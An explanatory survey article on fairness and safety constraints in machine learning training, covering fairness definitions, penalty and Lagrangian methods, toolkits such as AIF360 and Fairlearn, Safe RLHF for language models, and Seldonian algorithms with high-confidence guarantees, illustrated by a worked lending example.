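# Software tools that build moral constraints and audit features into AI training

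## What these tools do and the ideas they rest on

Some software changes how developers train an AI model so that the finished model meets an ethical requirement, called a moral constraint. The requirement might be that a lending model approves men and women at equal rates, that a medical model reveals almost nothing about any single patient, or that a chatbot's answers fit a written document of principles. Other software doesn't change the model's behaviour but makes violations easier to find. It adds an audit hook, which is anything in a model or its training that lets someone later check the model against a principle. The two are often combined. A toolkit, which is a packaged library such as IBM's AIF360 or the open-source Fairlearn, usually includes both measures of unfairness and algorithms for reducing it.

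### Principles without instructions

Demand for such software grew because published AI ethics principles rarely told developers how to apply them. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) reported that governments, companies and universities had issued more than 70 documents of these principles in three years. The documents broadly agreed, and a review of 84 of them found transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy in more than half. In a survey that Morley and colleagues cite, 79% of technology workers wanted practical resources for ethical questions.

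Morley and colleagues then reviewed 425 sources to find such resources and placed the methods they found on a grid, with five principles as rows and seven stages of development, from business case to monitoring, as columns. The methods were concentrated in statistical techniques for explaining a model's outputs during testing, and the deployment column was nearly empty. They concluded that most of the tools were not actionable because they came with little help on how to use them, and where open code existed, it often had limited documentation and required a high level of skill. They based this conclusion on reading the material rather than watching developers use it, and their search missed any tools that companies keep in-house.

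In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) reached a similar view by comparing principles from 29 countries with 121 attempts to carry principles out. Only 28 of the 121 were software. The rest included guidelines, laws, assessments and training courses. They named the lack of effective tools as one of the gaps. Their sample came from the reports and websites of officially recognised institutions, so it probably leaves out much academic code. Toolkits have multiplied since, though studies of practitioners suggest that many developers still do not use them.

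### How training works

A lender, for example, might want to predict which applicants will repay a loan. The developer starts with records of past borrowers. Each record has some features, such as income and existing debts, and an outcome, 1 for repaid and 0 for defaulted. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the scores don't yet predict repayment.

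The developer also chooses a loss, the number that training tries to make small. A simple one is the average squared error over the n past borrowers:

loss = (1/n) × Σ (score − outcome)²

If a borrower repaid but the model gives them a score of 0.3, they add (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, to the sum. For each weight, the training algorithm calculates which direction of change would lower the loss and moves the weight a small step that way. After the step, the same borrower might score 0.4 and add only 0.36. The algorithm repeats this, often many thousands of times, until the loss stops falling.

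Large language models go through the same loop on a far larger scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers collect and filter data, "pre-train" the model on billions or trillions of examples, then refine it in "post-training". Post-training includes both further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Reinforcement learning is a natural place to reward answers that fit a written principle.

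The loss above has no terms for groups, privacy or rules of conduct. If the quickest way to lower the average error is to predict well for a large group and badly for a small one, training will push the model toward doing that.

### A lending example

Suppose the lender's trained model sorts applicants into three score bands, and 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan.

| Score band | Share who repay | Applicants in A | Of whom repay | Applicants in B | Of whom repay |
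|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 50 | 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Middle | 60% | 30 | 18 | 30 | 18 |
| Low | 20% | 20 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| All | | 100 | 67 | 100 | 46 |

The lender approves the High and Middle bands, where most people repay, and refuses the Low band. This rule is right for 155 of the 200 applicants (77.5%), since 99 approved applicants repay and 56 refused applicants would have defaulted. No other rule based only on the bands is right for more applicants. The rule approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

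The rule doesn't use group membership, so deleting that column from the data would change nothing here. Deletion also tends to fail because a model can often infer a person's group from a combination of other features, a problem that *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls redundant encoding. A developer who wants to address the gap has to define an acceptable model, and three definitions dominate the field.

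**Demographic parity** requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(approve | group A) = P(approve | group B)

The lender's approval rates for the two groups differ by 30 percentage points, so its rule fails this definition. People who favour the definition often start from the idea that both groups have an equal claim to what is on offer. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, so long as the percentages match. They also object that it rules out perfect foresight. Here, a lender who knew exactly who would repay would approve 67 people in A and 46 in B, and would fail the test.

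**Equalized odds**, the definition that Hardt and colleagues propose instead, requires both groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay (the true positive rate) and the same approval rate among people who would default (the false positive rate). The lender with perfect foresight meets both requirements, but the actual rule meets neither. It approves 63 of the 67 repayers in A (94%) but 36 of the 46 in B (78%), and 17 of the 33 defaulters in A (52%) but 14 of the 54 in B (26%). An applicant from B who would repay is therefore over three times as likely to be turned away as one from A. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only that the true positive rates match.

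The weakness of equalized odds is that it relies on the recorded outcome. If people in group B defaulted more often because earlier lenders had charged them more, a model with equal error rates measured against those defaults perpetuates that injustice.

**Calibration** applies to the score rather than the decision. It requires that, within each group, the fraction of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score. The example meets this requirement exactly, because a Middle score means a 60% chance of repayment in both groups. A loan officer who reads the score therefore has no reason to treat the two groups differently.

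One might hope to have all of these at once. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration conflicts with a version of equalized odds for scores, under which repayers have the same average score in both groups and so do defaulters. The core of the argument fits in a few lines. When scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals p, the share of the group that repays. Let repayers average a score of x and defaulters a score of y. Then

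p = px + (1 − p)y, and so p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same as well, unless prediction is perfect. In that case x is 1, y is 0, and the fraction on the right is undefined. In the example, 67% of A and 46% of B repay, so the averages must differ. Repayers average 0.78 in A and 0.63 in B.

The theorem explained a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates the chance that a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Other analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, the two sides were applying different conditions. Developers who use a toolkit must choose between these conditions themselves.

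### Before, during or after training

Once the developer has picked a definition, there are three places to apply it.

Pre-processing changes the data before training starts. A common method, reweighing, gives records different weights so that group and outcome become statistically unrelated. In the lending data, a repayer from B would count 1.23 times and a repayer from A 0.84 times, with defaulters adjusted the opposite way, so that the weighted repayment rate is 56.5% in both groups. The developer can then use the data with any learning algorithm, which Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, considers the main advantage of pre-processing. Ferrara also notes that pre-processing can destroy useful patterns and often lacks strong guarantees about how much accuracy will be lost.

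Balanced data also does not ensure balanced decisions. A model trained on the reweighed records but given only the score bands would estimate the chance of repayment at 88%, 59% and 23%. The estimates for the High and Middle bands are still above 50%, so the lender approves the same people and the gap remains 30 points. Pre-processing is popular nonetheless. Among the GitHub projects in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 37.9% used it and 17.2% used post-processing.

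In-processing changes the training algorithm. The developer might add a penalty to the loss that grows with the gap between the groups, so that each adjustment of the weights accounts for both errors and fairness. Ferrara credits this approach with the best trade-off between the two. However, the developer needs access to the training process, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the methods as computationally demanding and harder to fit into an existing pipeline.

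Post-processing alters a trained model's outputs without retraining the model, for instance by setting a different approval threshold for each group. It can be used on a model that someone else built. But it openly treats people with identical scores differently because of their group, which many people find hard to accept and may cause legal problems.

These locations are harder to tell apart in language models, since a user's prompt is also a kind of data. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which proposes standard information sheets for bias-reduction methods, counts changes to prompts as pre-processing. It also adds a fourth location, intra-processing, for methods that act on a trained model while it produces an answer.

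Checking a model requires the same definitions and some statistics. The four-fifths rule from US employment practice treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. The lender's rule approves 50% of one group and 80% of the other, a ratio of 62.5%, which is below that threshold. Ferrara objects to comparing one number with one fixed threshold, because in small groups the number is mostly noise. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would hardly ever produce a gap of 30 points, but with ten in each, a difference of eight approvals to five could easily be luck.

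### Where people disagree

Researchers who want to constrain training think an algorithm finds better compromises when it accounts for both errors and fairness during training than when someone repairs its decisions later. Others think this is too weak, because a model can meet a constraint on past applicants and break it on the next ones, so they want a guarantee. Some build algorithms that return a model only if a statistical test shows, with a stated confidence, that the constraint will hold. In work on privacy, the guarantee is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result.

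A chatbot may have no approval rate to equalise, so several language model developers train their models on a document of written principles, which they call a constitution or a model spec.

Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving training unchanged and correcting decisions afterwards. They proved that if the original score is the best possible predictor, adjusting it after training yields the most accurate classifier that satisfies equalized odds. Real scores fall short of that ideal, and the case for constraining training instead depends largely on how far short they fall.

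Another camp focuses less on steering the model and more on making it checkable, either by giving it a structure that a person can read or by providing evidence that lets an outsider confirm how the developer trained it. Some critics doubt that software is the right remedy. In the lending example, they would ask why group B has so many applicants in the Low band, and whether a lender should rank people by this score at all.

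## Writing the moral requirement into the training objective

A lender might weigh those questions and still decide to rank applicants by score, as long as the two groups' approval rates stay within some limit of each other. The most direct way to get such a model is to include the limit in the optimization problem that training solves.

In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth make the general case for writing moral requirements into the training objective. Training optimizes only what the loss function includes, so people who care about fairness or privacy have to decide exactly what they mean by those terms and add that definition to the loss. A developer can then train models under stricter and looser versions of the requirement and compare how much accuracy each one loses. Kearns and Roth leave the choice among those models to people.

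*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by Google researchers, adds a practical argument. A requirement that a model find at least 80% of the true cases in India means the same thing whether the model has one such target or a hundred, and anyone can check afterwards whether the model meets it. The paper shows that many goals can be written as limits on how often a model returns a positive decision in some set of cases. One is demographic parity, which a developer can enforce even on records with no outcome because it doesn't depend on who repaid. Another is a limit on churn, the share of decisions that change when a new model replaces an old one.

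Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that correcting decisions after training requires information about each applicant's group, which a lender may not have when making the decision. If the developer enforces the requirement during training, only the training data need group labels. Correcting decisions afterwards is also not guaranteed to find the most accurate model that meets the requirement.

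### Adding a penalty to the loss

The simplest method adds a penalty, so that training minimises

error + w × unfairness

where w is a weight that the developer chooses beforehand. In 2012 Toshihiro Kamishima and colleagues published an early example, the prejudice remover, for logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Their measure of unfairness is

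Σ P(group, decision) × ln [P(decision | group) / P(decision)]

with the sum running over both groups and both decisions. It measures how much a decision reveals about an applicant's group. For the lender's rule it comes to about 0.05, and it falls to zero when the approval rates are equal.

A penalty only helps if the model can close the gap in approval rates without losing too much accuracy. The lender's model can't do this with the score bands alone. The most accurate rule with equal approval rates is to approve everyone, which is right for only 113 of the 200 applicants (56.5%).

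Suppose the model is also given each applicant's postcode, and that everyone in group A lives in one postcode and everyone in group B in another. The postcode doesn't improve prediction, since a Middle score means a 60% chance of repayment in both places, but a model trained with a fairness term can use it to refuse the Middle band in A's postcode only. Of the 30 people in that band, 18 would repay and 12 wouldn't, so refusing them all results in six fewer correct decisions than approving them all. It lowers A's approval rate from 80% to 50%, the same as B's, with an accuracy of 74.5%. Approving 30 more people from B's Low band instead would result in 18 fewer correct decisions.

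If the penalty is simply w times the gap in approval rates, training compares two totals:

approve A's Middle band: 0.225 + 0.30w

refuse A's Middle band: 0.255

The two totals are equal when w is 0.1. Any smaller weight changes nothing, and any larger one produces full parity. The lender could also refuse a random part of the band, but the total would then lie on a straight line between the other two, so no weight makes partial refusal the single best choice.

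In the example, the model reaches parity by treating people with the same score differently because of where they live, and so in effect because of their group. Critics object to this kind of treatment in post-processing, where it is easier to see.

### Training against an adversary

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) replaces the unfairness formula with a second model, the adversary, which learns to predict the group from the first model's output. In the lending example, an adversary that sees only the decision would do best by predicting A for everyone approved and B for everyone refused, which would be right for 130 of the 200 applicants (65%). If both groups had the same approval rate, it could do no better than a coin toss.

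The developer sets the definition of fairness by choosing what the adversary receives. Giving it only the model's output leads towards demographic parity. Adding the true outcome leads towards equalized odds, because the adversary then gains only from information about group membership in the output that the true outcome doesn't already contain. Training the adversary only on people who repaid their loans gives equal opportunity.

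The two models learn together. At each step, the algorithm first adjusts the adversary's weights to improve its predictions. It then adjusts the main model's weights in the direction opposite to

g − (the part of g that lies along h) − αh

Here g is the slope of the main model's loss and h is the slope of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the main model's weights. Moving against g reduces prediction errors. Subtracting the part of g that lies along h stops that movement from making the group easier to predict. The last term makes the group harder to predict, and the developer sets its strength, α.

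Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where the model received a person's group and a measurement correlated with it. Ordinary training gave both inputs positive weights, while adversarial training gave the group a negative weight, which cancelled the group information in the measurement. The lender's model uses the postcode in much the same way.

They then aimed for equalized odds in predicting, from a standard census dataset, whether a person earned more than $50,000. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5% for women and fell from 9.2% to 7.0% for men. The share of high earners the model missed went from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and from 36.7% to 43.5% for men. The gap in missed high earners narrowed almost entirely because the model missed more men.

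Zhang and colleagues call training with this method "often touchy" because poorly chosen settings make it diverge quickly. Their first attempts ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and they had to raise α gradually while shrinking the main model's steps. They proved that the method satisfies the chosen fairness definition if both models converge, but the proof makes assumptions about the shape of the loss that, as they acknowledge, neural networks mostly don't meet.

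### Setting a limit and solving a game

With a penalty or an adversary, the developer chooses a strength and finds out afterwards what gap it produces. Agarwal and colleagues let the developer state the gap. A lender who will accept 10 percentage points would solve

minimise error, subject to gap ≤ 0.10

A standard way to handle a limit like this is to fold it into a single expression with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which can't be negative:

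L = error + λ × (gap − 0.10)

Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player chooses the model to minimize L and the other chooses λ to maximize it. The second player gains by raising λ when the gap is over the limit, which increases the penalty for the violation, and does best with λ at zero when the gap is under the limit. The solution is an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing their own.

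For any given λ, the first player's task is ordinary training with adjusted penalties. One mistake among 200 applicants adds 1/200 to the error, and one more approval among A's 100 applicants adds 1/100 to the gap. Approving someone from A therefore adds a penalty equal to 2λ mistakes, and approving someone from B subtracts the same amount. Refusing a person in A's Middle band causes 0.2 more mistakes on average than approving them, so refusal becomes better once λ passes 0.1. Any training algorithm that accepts a different penalty for each record can do this step, so the method works with decision trees as well as logistic regression. Computer scientists call turning one problem into another in this way a reduction.

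λ starts the game at zero. After each round, it rises by a tenth of the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.10, or falls by a tenth of the shortfall. At first the model approves A's Middle band, the gap is 0.30, and λ rises by 0.02 a round. Once λ passes 0.1, the model refuses the band, the gap drops to zero, and λ falls by 0.01 a round. When λ drops below 0.1, the model approves the band again, and from then on it refuses the band in two rounds out of three.

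The average of these two models meets the lender's request, though neither model does so alone. Agarwal and colleagues' method returns a randomised classifier, which draws one of the models from the game at random for each applicant. Here it would approve a third of A's Middle band, giving approval rates of 60% and 50%, a gap of exactly 10 points, and an expected accuracy of 75.5%. The lender loses two points of accuracy, rather than the three it would lose under full parity.

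Their algorithm updates the multipliers by a multiplicative rule and stops when neither player could gain more than a small fixed amount. They prove that the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints. They also prove that, for new applicants, the result can miss the limit by at most a margin that shrinks as each group's training data grows.

An obvious drawback of the lottery is that two identical applicants can receive different decisions. *FIFA* (2022), a paper on fairness with imbalanced data, points out that the developer also has to store every intermediate model to make a prediction, which takes a lot of storage when the models are large. Agarwal and colleagues offer a grid search as an alternative, in which the developer trains one model for each of many fixed values of λ and keeps the one with the best balance between accuracy and fairness.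 This produces a single model that gives identical applicants the same decision, but the number of combinations to search grows quickly with the number of groups. With four groups, the search has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

The game-based method was tested on four datasets covering income, reoffending, bar exams and occupations. Nearly every method in the comparison reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the occupation data, where errors rose more. The game-based method generally matched or beat the others. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. Post-processing removed the gap but sometimes made more errors, though later comparisons have found that post-processing does just as well. All the methods had access to each person's group when making decisions, so these tests didn't measure how well a constrained model performs without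 that information. Grid search performed almost identically to the randomised classifier on new data, which suggests that a developer with two groups can often do without randomisation.

### Constraints or fixed penalties

The constraint gave the lender the 10-point gap it wanted, which a penalty proportional to the gap could not have done. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) use cases like this to argue that developers in general should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. They give three reasons.

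The mathematical reason is that the right weight may not exist. Their example is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x below some limit, with x between 0 and π/2. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, the answer is always π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is always 0, which is much further below the limit than necessary. The correct answer lies between these two, and no value of c gives it. This can happen whenever the trade-off curve between performance and the requirement is not convex, and with neural networks a developer can't tell in advance whether it is.

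Their practical reason is that searching for the right penalty weight can take many training runs. They trained a simple classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 values as the step size for updating a Lagrange multiplier, and 15 of them met the target. The constrained model was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the penalised model whose average came closest to 70%. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight. In another test, searching for the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a constraint needs one. Each constrained run took about 2% to 5% longer.

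The third reason is accountability. A limit of 10 points is a claim about the model that someone can check and dispute, and raising it to 15 visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 3 to 2 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty suits a soft preference or a quantity with no clear threshold. They also exempt penalties that apply only to violations. If the lender's penalty applied only to the part of the gap above 10 points, any weight over 0.1 would lead to a gap of exactly 10 points, provided the lender could decide part of the band by lot. Much of the advantage in that example therefore comes from stating the limit, and an adjustable multiplier is one of several ways to enforce it.

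Cotter and colleagues describe two difficulties with multipliers. The first is that, for neural networks, the game may have no equilibrium in which each player settles on a single choice, so training can swing between models indefinitely, as the lender's did. On the cosine example, Ramirez and colleagues had to damp the multiplier's movements before the method converged. The second is that an approval rate is based on a count of decisions. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no decision, so the rate has no slope for training to follow. Developers often substitute a smooth approximation, but a model can satisfy the approximation and still violate the actual limit.

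Cotter and colleagues' solution, the proxy-Lagrangian, uses the approximation only to adjust the model and the true count to adjust the multiplier. They prove that, given an idealised training step, the method needs to mix at most one more model than there are constraints. The lender, with one constraint, needed two. In practice they use ordinary training instead of the idealised step. They also test versions that return a single model, which have no guarantee.

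### The libraries

A developer doesn't have to program any of this from scratch. AIF360 is the broadest of the fairness toolkits. At launch, it had more than 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018, *AI Fairness 360*). Its pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing methods share an interface, so a developer can swap one for another and compare the results. The toolkit includes both the prejudice remover and adversarial debiasing. Version 0.6.1, which *BiMi Sheets* documented in May 2025, also includes the reductions method. According to that sheet, the gap between two groups under this method can be up to twice the bound that the user sets. This is because the method compares each group with the overall rate, and the groups can fall on opposite sides of it. A lender who wants a gap of at most 10 points would therefore set the bound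 at 5 points.

Fairlearn grew out of code that Agarwal and colleagues released at Microsoft, and it offers both the game and the grid search. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues still counted AIF360 and Fairlearn as the major toolkits for this work in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025).

Other libraries handle constraints of any kind, which suits developers who train neural networks. Google's TensorFlow Constrained Optimization implements the methods of Cotter and colleagues, including the proxy-Lagrangian, but Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2025) report in *Cooper* that it is no longer actively maintained. They wrote the Cooper library as its successor for PyTorch, to which most researchers had moved. The developer writes a function that returns the loss and the size of each constraint violation, and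 Cooper updates the model and the multipliers. Cooper also adds several update rules, including damped ones. Gallego-Posada and colleagues described it as actively maintained in April 2025, and three of them also wrote the case against fixed penalties.

The newest of these libraries, *humancompatible.train*, comes from the Czech Technical University in Prague. It is also for PyTorch, and it implements several algorithms that had not been implemented before. In September 2025, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) called it a work in progress and wrote that the field still had no industry standard.

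### A test on US Census data

The same group's benchmark tests such algorithms on real records. Kliachkin and colleagues used US Census Bureau survey data on 17,917 people in Oklahoma to train a small neural network to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000. In the data, 30.8% of white people did, compared with 20.7% of everyone else. They did not give the network race as an input. The constraint allowed the network's average loss on the two groups to differ by at most 0.005.

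They compared four constrained algorithms with ordinary training and with training that uses a penalty from the fairret library, running each ten times. Two of the four build on the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation to the usual multiplier term. The third, a switching method, checks the constraint at every step and then reduces either the errors or the violation. The fourth, Stochastic Ghost, solves a small approximate version of the whole problem at each step. The results below are averages on people who were not in the training data. In the two middle columns, zero means no difference between the groups.

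| Training method | Difference in positive predictions | Difference given the true outcome | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 0.098 | 0.155 | 20.9% |
| Fixed penalty | 0.091 | 0.141 | 21.1% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.058 | 0.114 | 24.4% |
| Smoothed augmented Lagrangian | 0.083 | 0.108 | 22.3% |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.086 | 0.123 | 23.9% |
| Switching method | 0.103 | 0.168 | 21.2% |

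Kliachkin and colleagues consider the two augmented Lagrangian methods the best compromise, but the plain version did much worse than ordinary training on another measure, whether a prediction means the same thing for both groups. The improvements are modest overall, probably in part because of the choice of constraint. The researchers limited the difference in loss because it changes smoothly, whereas the table reports differences in decisions. Both augmented Lagrangian methods met the limit on the training data and still left clear differences between the groups.

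The penalty had a similar effect to the lender's. As the weight rose from 0 to 2, the validation loss rose only from 0.406 to 0.421. It was 0.539 at a weight of 3 and 0.676 at 4, close to the 0.7 of a network that has learned nothing. The average violation fell below 0.01 only at weights of 3 and above.

Penalties did better in a second experiment, which used data from Virginia and divided people into five groups by marital status. After tuning, the penalised model performed about as well as the constrained ones, although it eventually broke the limit for divorced people in the test data. The constrained algorithms, especially the smoothed one, were less sensitive to their settings. The benchmark therefore supports the claim that constraints are easier to tune, but gives weaker support to the claim that they produce better models.

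Kliachkin and colleagues also reviewed the theory and found no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for the general case. Real problems combine three difficulties: the algorithm estimates both the loss and the constraints from samples, the constraints are upper limits rather than exact targets, and neural networks make the problem non-convex and non-smooth. Each existing proof assumes that at least one of these is absent. Good results in this area are therefore empirical, and the ones reported here came from a small network on a laptop.

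### The same device in language models

Language model developers face a similar conflict between usefulness and a moral requirement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward. If people have to express helpfulness and harmlessness in a single preference, the two goals conflict. For example, a refusal to explain how to commit a crime is harmless but unhelpful.

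Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separate the two. Their annotators ranked responses for helpfulness and, independently, for harmlessness, and marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. From these labels the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, whose score is above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones. The language model then solves

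maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

where d sets how strict the limit is. A Lagrange multiplier enforces it exactly as in the lending example. When the recent average cost is too high, the multiplier rises and training concentrates on reducing harm. When the cost is low enough, the multiplier falls and training returns to helpfulness.

They applied three rounds of this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. On the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, human judges also rated the final model 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues also tried replacing the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of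 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

The fall to 2.45% resulted from the whole procedure, not the multiplier alone. Between rounds, researchers attacked the model to find weaknesses and added the successful prompts to the training data. The comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's contribution better, though testing seven values over such a wide range is a coarse search. Separate labelling also seems to have helped. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

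Dai and colleagues first limited the cost of every response, then limited only the average cost because the stricter version was too hard to train. A model can therefore meet the limit while occasionally producing something very harmful. For example, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1. The cost model also misjudged whether a response was safe about 15% of the time in the second and third rounds.

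Later researchers have kept the formulation and changed how they solve it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the swinging seen in the lending example. This swinging matters because developers deploy the last model that training produces, which can be bad even when the average over all rounds is good. The paper proposes a modified update and proves that the final model converges. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, so the dispute over penalties continues here too. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer.

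The published evidence for this approach still comes largely from models far smaller than commercial ones. In August 2026, for example, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Dai and colleagues' problem as the standard test for a new algorithm, on a model with 70 million parameters. Meeting the limit in training also doesn't ensure that the finished model meets it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tries to address this with a statistical test.

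## Algorithms that come with a guarantee

Meeting a constraint on the training data is weak evidence that a model will meet it for new applicants. Training selects the model that performs best on those particular records, and some of that performance may be luck. Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound on how far a constrained model can exceed its limit on new people, but their algorithm returns a model even when that bound is large. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposes algorithms that return a model only when there is good evidence that the constraint will hold.

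Thomas and colleagues argue that an ordinary algorithm leaves the user to prevent harm, either by choosing a penalty weight or by ruling out dangerous models in advance. Both take statistical knowledge that a doctor or loan officer may not have. The researchers would shift this work to the algorithm's designer, so that the user only has to define the unwanted behaviour and say how often a failure is tolerable. They call such an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

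### The safety test

Suppose the lender wants a gap in approval rates of at most 10 percentage points and accepts a 5% chance of failure. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

P(gap of the returned model ≤ 0.10) ≥ 0.95

The algorithm randomly splits the lender's records into two parts and trains a single model, the candidate, on only the first. It then uses the second part to measure the candidate's gap and calculate a 95% upper confidence bound. This bound is the observed gap plus a margin for chance variation, wide enough that the bound falls below the true gap in at most 5% of samples. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

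Say the candidate approves 54% of group A and 50% of group B in a test set with 400 people from each. With approval rates near 50%, the bound is about

0.04 + 1.645 × √(0.25/400 + 0.25/400) = 0.098

where the square root is the standard error of the gap and 1.645 is the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound. At 9.8 points, the candidate passes. (The algorithm makes the same check with the groups swapped, which this candidate passes easily.) With only 100 people from each group, the same observed gap gives a bound of 15.6 points, and the lender gets no model.

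| Test people per group | Margin added | Bound for an observed gap of 4 points | Chance of passing if the true gap is 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11.6 points | 15.6 points | none |
| 400 | 5.8 points | 9.8 points | about half |
| 1,600 | 2.9 points | 6.9 points | 96% |

With 100 people per group, the margin alone exceeds the limit, so even a candidate with no gap would fail. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. This need for data is the main practical objection to the method, and it is hardest to meet for small minorities, who are often the people a fairness constraint is meant to protect.

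Because the designer knows the form of the test in advance, the algorithm can train the candidate model to be likely to pass. In the lending example, this means aiming for a gap of about 4 points instead of the 10-point limit. A model with a 4-point gap is right for 74.9% of applicants, compared with 75.5% for a model exactly at the limit.

The 1.645 comes from approximating the distribution of averages over large samples as a bell curve. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it depends on reasonable but not strictly true assumptions like this one. A strict version can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded quantity and any sample size. With 400 people per group, the lender's bound would then be 12.7 points, and the lender would need 833 people per group to pass with the same observed gap.

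The 95% applies to the whole procedure over repeated draws of data, and "No Solution Found" counts as a success. An algorithm that returned a model in only one run out of ten could therefore return a bad one in half of those cases and still satisfy the condition. The figure also applies only to a single attempt. A developer who kept submitting new models just over the limit, each with fresh test data, would have about an even chance of getting one accepted within 14 attempts.

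### Student grades and insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues tried the approach on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. Three standard methods, one of them a neural network, used nine entrance exams to predict students' average grades in their first three semesters. All three tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. Two quasi-Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with approximately 95% confidence.

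The researchers then predicted whether a student's average would be above 3.0, using five fairness definitions in turn, including demographic parity and equalized odds. They ran 250 trials with varying amounts of data. Only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably enforced all five definitions, without a significant loss of accuracy. Fairlearn and another method, Fairness Constraints, each behaved unfairly under at least one. This is partly to be expected, since a model that exactly meets its limit in training will exceed it on new data about half the time. A developer could set a tighter limit, and the researchers did try several settings of each method, but without a test the developer cannot know how tight the limit needs to be.

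The third experiment used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, who injects insulin before meals. The constraint was that a new dosing rule must not increase low blood sugar compared with the patient's existing rule. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that did, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it improved on the existing rule with one to five months of data. Until then, the patient kept the old rule. Returning "No Solution Found" does little harm when there is an acceptable fallback like this one, but a lender with no existing model would have nothing to use.

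Thomas and colleagues present all three experiments as proofs of principle and don't intend the insulin algorithm for clinical use. They accept that their framework can't prevent harm the user never thought to define. For example, a lender who limits only the gap in approval rates between groups gets no assurance that the model gives equal treatment to people who would repay. The lender's guarantee also holds only if future applicants resemble the people in the test data.

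In the grade classifier, the user writes the constraint as a formula using familiar statistics, such as the false positive rate for women. Members of the group later released the Seldonian Toolkit, an open-source Python library that takes constraints in a similar form.

### Testing a language model for harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies this procedure to Safe RLHF. While Safe RLHF limits only the average harm score from its cost model, the high-confidence version limits an inflated figure during training:

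average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ limit

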